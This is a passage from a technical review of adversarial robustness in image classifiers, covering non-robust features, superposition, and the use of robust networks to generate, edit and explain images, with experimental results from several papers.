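where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same data. The first term fools f, and the second keeps the other networks correct. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the resulting images fooled f 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on a shifted-label set of these images got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right.

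Nakkiran also built a task without fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. After a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

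Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed only that some do, so fixing faults such as overfitting won't make networks robust. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images don't transfer between networks and that a new network can't learn from them, which fits their account of transfer. Both points seem right. But Nakkiran's repeat of the original experiment shows that the outcome depends on the attack. With ordinary PGD under the ℓ∞ budget, the new network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the true one 23.7%, so networks can learn the invisible patterns but don't always prefer them to visible ones.

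Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtaining a similar effect without altering any images. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, used it to relabel the training set, and kept only the 18,768 images it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. On this reading, the labels pass on what the first network learned, a process known as distillation, and adversarial changes aren't needed.

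Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass as "frog", and the new network will learn a real but crude association. They added that Nakkiran's images also have labels that match a network's predictions, yet a new network learns almost nothing useful from them. Their reply explains why Wallace's network learns something true. But green backgrounds are visible, so learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of invisible features. The evidence for invisible features comes from the shifted labels, where the visible content is misleading.

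### Features that only help when there are labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that a real feature should help with other kinds of learning as well as predicting labels. They note that an attacker can plant a meaningless mark in training images and make a network rely on it to predict labels.

Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust datasets as described above and trained networks on them with four methods, one of which was ordinary training with labels. The other three use no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to match differently altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and the last method trains it as a diffusion model. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with original images.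 On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with labelled training and 0.141 with a diffusion model, compared with 0.880 and 0.861 for robust features.

Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods.

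Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. Their measurements support that description, but not the stronger claim in their title that these features are not real. A method that trains without labels learns whatever helps it match or rebuild images. A faint pattern hardly affects that, even if it predicts the label perfectly, so one would expect these methods to miss it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes the opposite view, treating such features as useful for predicting the labels of natural images and suggesting that people may fail to recognise them only because of the limits of human perception. The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over what "real" should mean. Nobody disputes that a network that relies on these patterns can raise a class score without adding anything a person would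 notice, which is the important fact for generating images.

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test classifiers trained on the robust dataset. A classifier trained with labels kept 18.93% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, the classifier from the least robust of the four training methods kept only 0.23%. Filtering the data therefore provides some of the robustness of adversarial training but does not replace it.

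### Recovering an image from its representation

The procedure for building the robust dataset is also a way to look inside a network. Engstrom and colleagues, in their work on robust representations, took a seed x₁ and a target image x₂ and searched for the change δ that makes their representations match:

minimise over δ: ‖ R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂) ‖₂

R(x) is the representation of x. If the representation describes what is in a picture, the result should look like x₂.

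With a standard network, the resulting image usually looked like the starting image, x₁. Its representation nearly matched the target's, so the last layer gave both images nearly the same class scores, even though they looked nothing alike. With a robust network, the result resembled the target in its main features, though not in every detail. This held when the search started from different photographs and from random noise.

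Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the image could move from the seed. A small change was enough to bring a standard network's representation of the image close to that of the target. The robust network's representation came close only when the limit was far larger than the one used in its training. Training on small changes had therefore affected the robust network's behaviour well beyond the range it was trained on. Even when the limit was too tight for a good match, some recognisable features of the target appeared in the image.

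The method also worked for photographs of things outside the nine animal groups the network was trained on, and for artificial patterns. A robust representation must therefore contain more information about an image than is needed to choose among the network's labels. Mixing two representations in steps and recovering an image from each mixture gave plausible in-between pictures, whereas mixing the pixels directly overlays one picture on the other.

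It would be a mistake to conclude that a standard representation contains little about the image. Earlier researchers had recovered recognisable pictures from standard networks, either by favouring natural-looking images during the search or by training a second network to do the inversion. The trouble with a standard network is that many images share nearly the same representation, and most of them look like noise laid over something else. An unaided search finds one of those first. (Images that differ in their pixels but match inside a network are called metamers, and researchers have used them to compare networks with people.)

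In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021), Rojas-Gomez and colleagues train the second network, or decoder, to turn the features of a classifier such as AlexNet, an early image network, back into pixels. The trained decoder needs a single pass per image instead of thousands of search steps. They report more accurate reconstructions from robust features than from standard ones. Because a decoder learns about natural images during its own training, its pictures are weaker evidence about the classifier than those of Engstrom and colleagues. The comparison between robust and standard features is still informative, because the decoder has the same advantage in both cases.

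### What a single activation responds to

Raising a single activation in a robust network's representation produces the same recognisable pattern from different seeds, as the first section described. To check this without relying on synthesis, Engstrom and colleagues chose activations at random and found the real test photographs that produced the highest values. These photographs contained the same patterns as the synthesised images. Several classes could share some of the patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, so the network has learned something more general than one template per class. Raising an activation but stopping the optimisation early adds its pattern to an existing photograph.

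For standard networks, small random shifts and rotations during the search made the pictures more attractive, but most activations still didn't correspond to anything people could name. The evidence comes from looking at pictures, and Engstrom and colleagues did not count how many of the robust network's activations a person could identify. A picture of what raises an activation most may also leave out things that raise it less.

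### Features that share neurons

If standard networks have activations that mean nothing to people, one possible reason is that each takes part in several features at once. A layer with d neurons has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading off feature j then gives

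aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from other features. It stays small on natural images because few features are active at a time. An attacker, however, can activate many features slightly. A hundred features with an activity of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.2 add 1.0 to the reading, as much as feature j would contribute if it were fully present.

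Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a small network trained to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. When each feature was present less often, the network stored more features and became easier to attack, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the network stored and roughly halved their overlap.

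To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different budgets. They couldn't measure superposition directly in these networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. When allowed the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed robust networks' activations more accurately, which suggests less overlap. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351.

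Superposition predicts both findings, but they are only indirect evidence for it. A robust network's activations might be easier to reconstruct because they are simpler, regardless of how much their features overlap. A dictionary learned from ordinary photographs might also need more entries for any unusual input. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't vary superposition in the ResNets, so they can't tell how much of the vulnerability it causes.

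Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more exact prediction. In a small linear network, the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ ( wₖ − wⱼ )

where W maps the input to the narrow layer and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The network therefore determines in advance how much the attack should change each input, including inputs that concern neither class. The attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, while random changes had about 0. Attacks also transferred more often between networks that had arranged their features in similar ways, with success rising from 5% to 98%. Vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores showed the same kind of structure.

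Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. It isn't necessary in the made-up task with 10,000 weak inputs, where a linear classifier with a separate weight for every input is easy to fool even though no features share a neuron. So superposition doesn't replace the account of Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments concern which patterns in the data a network can learn from. Superposition is about how the network stores those patterns, and an attack can exploit both.

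### What robust training removes and what it may add

"Removes" is slightly too strong a word for what happens to non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues worked out a case in which each class is a Gaussian cloud, with centres at μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The standard classifier gives each independent direction a weight of μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance in that direction. Robust training finds the same centres but, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, replaces Σ with

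Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + ( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )^½

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the training budget grows. Take one direction with μ = 1 and σ² = 1, and another with μ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01. The standard weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies mostly on the direction in which the classes are only 0.2 apart. With 1/λ = 0.1, the robust weights are about 0.84 and 0.73. The fragile direction still counts, but it no longer dominates.

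Such features carry real information, which helps explain why robust networks label fewer unaltered photographs correctly. Losing them also changes which visible cues matter. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that standard networks tend to rely on surface texture where people rely on shape. For example, they often label a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. This would be expected if fine texture is among the cues that small changes disrupt most easily.

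Robust networks still keep some texture information, however. Style transfer repaints one picture with the colours and textures of another by matching statistics of a network's activations. It works well with VGG, an older network design, but fails with standard ResNets. In the Distill discussion, Reiichiro Nakano showed that it works with a robust ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then measured how far a small attack can move each layer's output, relative to the typical distance between the outputs for two images. The early layers of VGG were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet, and in both networks the robust layers were the ones that worked for style transfer. Even the last layer of the robust ResNet gave some result, so texture information must survive that far.

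The best reason to think that robust training adds features comes from reusing networks on new tasks. Salman and colleagues found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) that robust ImageNet networks often did better than standard ones when adapted to other classification tasks, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet itself. If adversarial training only removed features, we would expect robust networks to transfer worse. There are two possible explanations for the better transfer. A network that can't rely on fragile patterns may have to learn others that it would not otherwise have learned. Or the standard network may have the same features but store them in a form that is harder to reuse, which would fit both the superposition results and the success of decoders on standard representations.

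## Generating images by raising a class score

Raising one activation in a robust network adds one pattern to a picture, so raising a class score, which combines all the activations, should add all the patterns that count towards the class. Santurkar and colleagues used this to generate pictures without starting from a photograph. Their search always turns the same seed into the same picture, so they needed different seeds to generate different pictures.

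### From a blurred seed to a picture

They drew the seeds from a simple statistical model of each class. On ImageNet, the procedure for a class y is:

1. Shrink every training photograph of the class by a factor of 4, from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56.
2. Compute the mean μ of the shrunken photographs and their covariance Σ, a table of how each pair of pixel values varies together.
3. Draw a random image from the normal (Gaussian) distribution with that mean and covariance.
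4. Enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels by turning each pixel into a 4 by 4 block. The result is the seed x₀.
5. Run targeted PGD from x₀ towards class y for 60 steps of size 1, keeping the picture within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the seed.

The classifier is the ResNet-50 with a training budget of 3. Shrinking the photographs saves memory because the covariance has an entry for every pair of pixel values. Each class would need more than 22 billion entries at full size, compared with about 89 million at the smaller size.

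Drawing from this distribution amounts to overlaying all the photographs of the class with random weights:

x₀ = μ + (1/√n) · Σᵢ zᵢ (xᵢ − μ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the shrunken photographs, and each zᵢ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An ImageNet class has about 1,200 photographs, so mixing them gives a blurred seed with no recognisable objects, but it keeps colours and a rough layout typical of the class. If most photographs of a ship have sky above and water below, most of the seeds will too.

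Two ImageNet-size images with uniformly random pixel values are typically about 158 apart, so a synthesis budget of 40 keeps the picture fairly close to its seed, and it probably inherits much of the seed's colouring and composition. For CIFAR-10, the typical distance is only 23 and the budget is 30, so the picture need not resemble its seed.

PGD lowers the cross-entropy loss, which in terms of the logits l is

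L = −l_y + log Σₖ exp(lₖ)

Lowering the scores in general reduces the second term, but need not add any features of the class to the image. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), Zhu, Ma and colleagues dropped this term and judged the resulting CIFAR-10 ships to be better, consistent with what Kaur and colleagues had found for smoothed classifiers.

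Santurkar and colleagues show randomly chosen pictures rather than the best ones, and describe them as diverse and realistic. The classifier behind the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, below the 57.90% that Engstrom and colleagues measured for a robust ResNet-50 with the same training budget. Low accuracy is less of a handicap than it seems because many errors can be between similar classes. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, and even if a network often confuses two breeds, raising its score for either one can still add fur, ears and a muzzle to the image.

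These results are from 2019, and robust classifiers have improved since. The networks that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tested in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) include one with 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, and ImageNet networks that label at least 70% of unaltered photographs correctly.

### Scores against BigGAN

Santurkar and colleagues compared their pictures with those of BigGAN, then the state of the art on ImageNet. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The researchers computed the Inception Score from 50,000 pictures, with equal numbers from each class.

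| Images | IS, CIFAR-10 | IS, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| WGAN-GP, an earlier GAN | 8.4 | 11.6 | – |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN on IS but did much worse on FID. On CIFAR-10, its IS was lower than either GAN's. Image size complicates the ImageNet comparison a little, because BigGAN's pictures were 256 by 256 pixels. At 128 by 128, BigGAN's IS was only 166.5.

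They attribute the split between the two measures to the pictures being adversarial examples. Such examples often transfer between networks, so the Inception network is likely to label them with high confidence, which raises the IS. A GAN's generator, by contrast, learns to make images that its discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, which is closer to what FID measures.

*On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) describes noise images that, like Barratt and Sharma's, got a high IS (94 at CIFAR-10 size and 136 at ImageNet size). *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019), which concerns another kind of generator that follows a network's input gradients, warns that such searches inflate IS and recommends FID instead. But in the 2022 experiments, noise images optimised to have nearly the same Inception activations as real ImageNet photographs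 reached an FID of 1.05, far better than BigGAN's. All these noise images were optimised directly against the Inception network, whereas the pictures from the robust ResNet-50 could inflate IS only through patterns that carried over from ResNet-50 to Inception.

It isn't clear how much of the 259.0 comes from such hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that a new network could learn almost nothing about the target class from small attacks on a robust network, unlike attacks on a standard one. Exaggeration could also produce the split between IS and FID. If raising the class score exaggerates the visible features of a class, with stronger colours and repeated parts, the Inception network will label the picture confidently, but FID will still be worse because the picture differs from a photograph. IS also doesn't measure variety within a class, so many copies of one convincing picture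 per class would get the maximum score.

Pushing the score too far may make images less realistic. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) used the same kind of seeds with a robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. FID worsened from 61.84 after 7 PGD steps of size 1 to 66.15 after 10.

### What the seed supplies

Because the seed already has some of the look of its class, part of the credit for the finished picture belongs to it. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) gives a rough idea of how much. It reports an FID of 117.62 and an IS of 3.64 for images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class, with no classifier to improve them. (The fitting method was slightly different, and used only the 200 main directions in which the images vary.)

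In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) used the same robust CIFAR-10 network to compare different seeds, and repeated part of the comparison with a version trained under an ℓ2 limit instead of an ℓ∞ one. Besides random noise and Gaussian seeds, they tried seeds of their own, made by adding random amounts of a class's principal components (its main directions of variation) to the class average.

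| Network | Seed | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Random noise | 1.82 | 357.21 |
| ℓ∞ | Gaussian for each class | 7.18 | 64.98 |
| ℓ∞ | Principal components | 7.66 | 97.38 |
| ℓ2 | Gaussian for each class | 8.75 | 27.71 |
| ℓ2 | Principal components | 8.97 | 30.74 |

Starting from random noise, the ℓ∞ network produced pictures with saturated colours and no object shapes. Their FID was about three times that of unmodified Gaussian images. Starting from Gaussian seeds, the same network produced pictures that matched their labels, with roughly half the FID and twice the IS of unmodified Gaussian images. The figures for unmodified images come from a different study, so only large differences are meaningful, but these are large. The classifier clearly improves a seed that contains some class information, as the Gaussian seeds do, but this network could not make up for its absence in random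 noise.

Seeds also limit variety. In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) re-examined the pictures made from principal-component seeds. Most of the cars were red, and the aeroplanes and birds had nearly identical backgrounds. They suspect that redness is one of the strongest variations among the training pictures of cars, so the seeds overrepresent it. They then picked one training image, found the images of the same class that most resembled it, and computed the principal components of that small group alone. This made the pictures more varied, but they lost some fine detail.

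In another experiment, the group could include images from other classes. The search then raised the scores of other classes more than that of the target class, and unwanted features appeared in the picture. Evidently, a robust classifier's gradients don't always correct a misleading seed.

### Starting from noise

Salvatore and colleagues asked a different question: what are all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class? They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c:

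{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Despite the name, the definition does not refer to human perception. It also excludes many real photographs, because robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to the right class, even for test images they label correctly.

They sampled the set by starting from an image of uniformly random pixel values and repeatedly taking a step that raised log p(c | x), clipping pixel values to the valid range each time. They stopped once the probability passed 0.9. Each step lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the search has the same goal as Santurkar and colleagues' method. Some networks needed added noise, momentum or a different optimiser, and the search failed altogether for two combinations of network and class.

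To measure how widely the samples spread, Salvatore and colleagues used the participation ratio. It starts from the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D of the samples' covariance, which are the variances along its main directions:

d = ( Σⱼ λⱼ )² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k. If the variances are unequal, d is lower than the number of directions in which the samples vary. With one direction of variance 10 and a hundred of variance 0.1, for example, d is only about 4, although the samples vary in 101 directions. A low d for photographs therefore means that a few broad differences, such as overall brightness, account for most of the variance, not that a few numbers could describe the photographs.

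For natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, the participation ratio was about 10. For a standard network's perceptual manifold it was about 3,060, close to the maximum of 3,072, and even for the most robust networks it was about 250. A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for natural images, at least 500 for the standard network and at least 150 for the most robust ones. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

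The samples themselves mostly looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues show examples from four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Recognisable classes | Their participation ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | – |
| 43.21% | None | – |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | About 300 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 80 to 140 |

In the network with 43.21% accuracy under attack, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable pictures, and only for the classes with the lowest ratios. On ImageNet, samples from the most robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

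Salvatore and colleagues see this as the reason that adversarial examples exist. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a set with thousands of dimensions fills much of image space, and every image has a member of every class's set close by. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, more robust ones did have lower-dimensional sets that lay farther from random images. They also worked out a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid then includes the term

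(D − d) / 6

so each dimension that the set lacks adds a sixth. This helps to explain why standard networks are so fragile, but it gives less support to the idea that robust networks must match the dimension of natural images. By this term alone, going from 250 dimensions to 10 would increase the distance by only about 4%.

The participation ratios for standard networks are almost exactly what the starting noise would give. For the million samples used in these estimates, uniform noise has an expected ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size. A standard network becomes confident after such a small change that the samples are still essentially the noise they started from. This is a serious flaw, since almost any random image is close to images that the network confidently assigns to the class. But we can't infer much from these ratios about the shape of the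 set elsewhere, for example near photographs. The lower ratios of robust networks are more informative, because the search had to change the noise substantially for those networks.

However, the threshold may account for part of the drop. Robust networks are less confident than standard networks about ordinary images, so a probability of 0.9 is a stricter requirement for them.

### Why the two results differ

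Santurkar and colleagues obtained realistic pictures of a thousand classes from a network that was only 45% accurate. Salvatore and colleagues mostly obtained noise from much better networks. The two procedures have the same objective but differ in several other ways:

| | Santurkar and colleagues | Salvatore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Draw from a Gaussian fitted to the class | Uniform noise |
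| Limit in adversarial training | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| Limit on distance from the seed | 30 on CIFAR-10, 40 on ImageNet | None |
| Length of the search | 60 steps | As many steps as needed |
| Stopping rule | After the last step, whatever the confidence | At 90% confidence (80% on ImageNet) |

The evidence is best for the seed. In the 2024 comparison by Mirza and colleagues, changing only the seed raised the FID of one ℓ∞ network from 65 to 357.

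The kind of adversarial training matters too, but it can't be the main reason. With Gaussian seeds, images from the ℓ2 network in that comparison had less than half the FID of those from the ℓ∞ network. Yet ℓ∞ networks can generate recognisable images if the seed is good. Mirza and colleagues got an IS of 7.96 from principal-component seeds, using an ℓ∞ network with 49.25% accuracy under attack. The network with 43.21% accuracy under attack in Salvatore and colleagues' examples was not much less robust, but it produced nothing recognisable from noise in any of the ten classes.

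The stopping rule probably matters most when the search starts from noise. The less robust a network is, the less the search has to change the noise to reach 90% confidence, and the more the result will look like noise. For the lowest-dimensional sets, the search moved the image a distance of about 24, slightly more than the typical distance between two random images. For the highest-dimensional sets, it barely moved the image. Santurkar and colleagues ran PGD without such a stopping rule, and its steps stay the same size even when the classifier's confidence is near 100%.

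Robustness seems to help when the search starts from noise, but not when it starts from principal-component seeds. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable samples from noise. With principal-component seeds, Mirza and colleagues found that the most robust of four ℓ∞ networks, with 70.69% accuracy under attack, had the worst FID, at 97, while the other three scored between 67 and 73. This may be because these seeds already look roughly natural, so the search doesn't have to change them as much.

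Longer searches from noise have had mixed results. When Engstrom and colleagues raised single activations of an ℓ2 network with practically no limit on the change, they got recognisable patterns even from noise. But the noise-seeded pictures of Mirza and colleagues had no recognisable shapes either, although their search did not stop at 90% confidence. Their network was trained under an ℓ∞ limit on small CIFAR-10 pictures, and either difference might explain the result. Yin's figures for Gaussian seeds also show that a longer search doesn't help every seed.

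Salvatore and colleagues ran their search on a standard CLIP model, starting from noise and stopping when the similarity between image and text reached 0.6. Photographs typically reach about 0.3 with simple descriptions. All the results looked like noise, and the participation ratio was as high for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) also raises CLIP's similarity score, but it uses several CLIP models and altered copies of the image. Like Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method, it builds the image by summing components at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224. It produces natural-looking pictures without adversarial training.

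Like the blurred seed, the coarse components in that method favour large patches of colour over differences between neighbouring pixels. In photographs, coarse detail is much stronger than fine detail, with power falling roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. The pictures from *Direct Ascent Synthesis* follow this rule. In Salvatore and colleagues' study, samples from standard networks had equal power at all frequencies, as white noise does, while samples from robust networks came closer to the natural pattern but did not match it.

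The two results are therefore compatible. A robust network confidently assigns a class to some images that look like the class and many that don't, and a search tends to end at one of these images near its seed. Testing both kinds of seed with both stopping rules on a single network would show how much the seed and the stopping rule each affect the result.

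## Editing images, explaining decisions and guiding other generators

Unlike generation, which starts from a seed with little worth keeping, editing starts from a picture that should mostly be preserved, so the search also needs a rule about what may change. Santurkar and colleagues used robust classifiers for five editing tasks, mainly by changing that rule and the starting image.

### Five tasks for one gradient

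| Task | Starting image | Objective for the new image x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | Photograph x with a blank patch | minimise L(x′, y) + λ·‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂ |
| Super-resolution | Small picture x_L, enlarged to ↑(x_L) | minimise L(x′, y) with ‖x′ − ↑(x_L)‖ ≤ ε |
| Translation | Photograph x of another class | minimise L(x′, y) with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε |
| Sketch-to-image | Hand-drawn sketch x | the same as for translation |
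| Feature painting | Photograph x | maximise R(x′)_f − λ·‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖ |

L is the cross-entropy loss for the target class y, and R(x′)_f is a single activation in the representation. The mask m is 1 inside the region to be changed and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two images value by value. The terms with λ therefore penalise changes outside the region but not inside it.

For inpainting, Santurkar and colleagues blanked out a random 60-by-60-pixel square in each animal photograph and filled it with the photograph's average colour. The search needs the animal's class, which the classifier can usually predict from the damaged photograph. They ran 720 steps of size 0.1 with a budget of 21. (Their appendix swaps the step count and step size, which would mean a tenth of a step.) If the whole change falls inside the square, this budget allows about 51 brightness levels per value. Many repaired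 photographs closely resembled the originals, some had plausible but different fillings, and others were plainly wrong. The objective has no term for matching the filling to its surroundings, so where they do match, the classifier's gradient must be responding to the picture as a whole.

Super-resolution means producing a large, sharp picture from a small one. Here the search started from a crude enlargement that turns each pixel into a block. When the small picture was a shrunken photograph, Santurkar and colleagues could compare the result with the original, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

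PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 1 / MSE )

PSNR rises as MSE, the mean squared difference between pixel values, falls, so a higher PSNR is better. For photographs shrunk eightfold, the classifier's pictures scored 21.53, and bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge pictures smoothly, scored 21.30. The confidence intervals don't overlap, but the difference is tiny, corresponding to a typical error of about 21.4 brightness levels instead of 22.0. The classifier's pictures look much sharper than the interpolated ones, especially around the parts that identify the animal. PSNR hardly reflects this, because a sharp edge in slightly the wrong place produces a larger squared error than a blurred edge.

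To translate images between classes, Santurkar and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three pairs, which were horses and zebras, apples and oranges, and summer and winter landscapes. The method needs no matched pictures, such as a horse and a zebra in the same pose. Raising the score of the other class changed colours and textures and added stripes. Sketch-to-image also raises a class score. Starting from animals drawn by a graduate student with no training in art, the search added realistic detail while keeping the main features of each drawing. Feature painting raises one activation instead of a class score, which let the researchers add grass to one part of a photograph and then sky to another.

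One zebra-to-horse translation failed when the horse-and-zebra classifier was trained under an ℓ∞ limit instead of the usual ℓ2 limit. The classifier seemed to have linked "horse" to blue sky, so raising the horse score did not produce a convincing horse. Santurkar and colleagues blame the easy task, since a network that only has to separate two classes may rely on the background. They expect richer datasets to help, and they also obtained translations from a classifier trained on all of ImageNet. But the ℓ2 classifier was trained on the same easy task and produced better translations, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

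Later editing tools combine the classifier with other networks. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) let a user move or reshape an object by drawing its new outline. Their search starts from random noise and combines gradients from three networks. A classifier preserves what the picture shows, a small network trained on the single photograph enforces the new outline, and a discriminator keeps the local textures similar to the original's. The classifier's training budget was only 0.05, compared with 3 for the ImageNet classifier of Santurkar and colleagues. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues report that this small budget keeps the accuracy of a standard classifier while giving more structured gradients, and that strongly robust classifiers tend to miss fine edges and details. Missing these details would make sense if adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on them. Because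 the other networks also shape the finished picture, it is weak evidence about what the classifier has learned.

### Counterfactual explanations

The blue sky spoiled an edit, but it also revealed something about the classifier that its accuracy would not have shown. Visual counterfactual explanations are edits made to study a classifier in this way, by showing how an image would have to change for the classifier to decide differently. For example, an edited X-ray can show what would have led to another diagnosis.

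Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define the counterfactual of an image x for a target class t as

x⁽ᵗ⁾ = arg max of p(t | z) over all valid images z with ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε

A counterfactual here is the change within a fixed budget that maximizes the classifier's confidence in a target class, so the result depends on the budget. The term is often used instead for the smallest change that flips the decision. The target can also be the class the classifier already predicts, in which case the result shows what would increase its confidence in that prediction.

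The formula is the same as for a targeted attack, so with a standard classifier the search adds only noise. The noise is in a sense a correct answer, because adding it changes the classifier's decision, but it doesn't show a person which visible features matter.

Robust classifiers add visible features, but Augustin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are still too confident about images that contain none of their classes. This matters for explanations. If a classifier can be confident without any features of the class, the features in a counterfactual may not be what made it confident. Their method, RATIO, therefore adds a second term to adversarial training:

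minimise over θ: E_in[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ εᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ · E_out[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ εₒ of L(θ, x + δ, u) ]

The first expectation is over ordinary training images, and the second is over unrelated images, for which the target u gives every class the same probability. The attack alters an unrelated image to make the network confident, and training teaches the network to remain unsure. For CIFAR-10, the unrelated images came from a collection of 80 million small pictures, and εₒ was 1.

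| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, ℓ2 attack of 0.5 | Mean confidence on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, εᵢ = 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| RATIO, εᵢ = 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 31.9% |
| RATIO, εᵢ = 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. RATIO came much closer to that than adversarial training did, and it also improved accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, it did so while accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.2% at εᵢ = 0.5. Augustin and colleagues report that RATIO networks usually become confident only after features of the target class appear, and that the contrast with adversarial training is greatest when the search starts from an unrelated image.

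The extra term acts only within a distance of 1 from the unrelated pictures. It may therefore not remove the noise-like but confidently classified images that Salvatore and colleagues found by starting from random pixels. This is less of a concern for counterfactuals that start from photographs.

### Which pixels a counterfactual changes

An explanation is easier to read if little changes. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found that ℓ2 counterfactuals on ImageNet alter the whole picture, including background that has nothing to do with the object. This follows from how the limit spreads a change. If the score is roughly linear, the best change under a limit on ‖δ‖ₚ moves each pixel value by an amount proportional to

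| gradient |^( 1 / (p − 1) )

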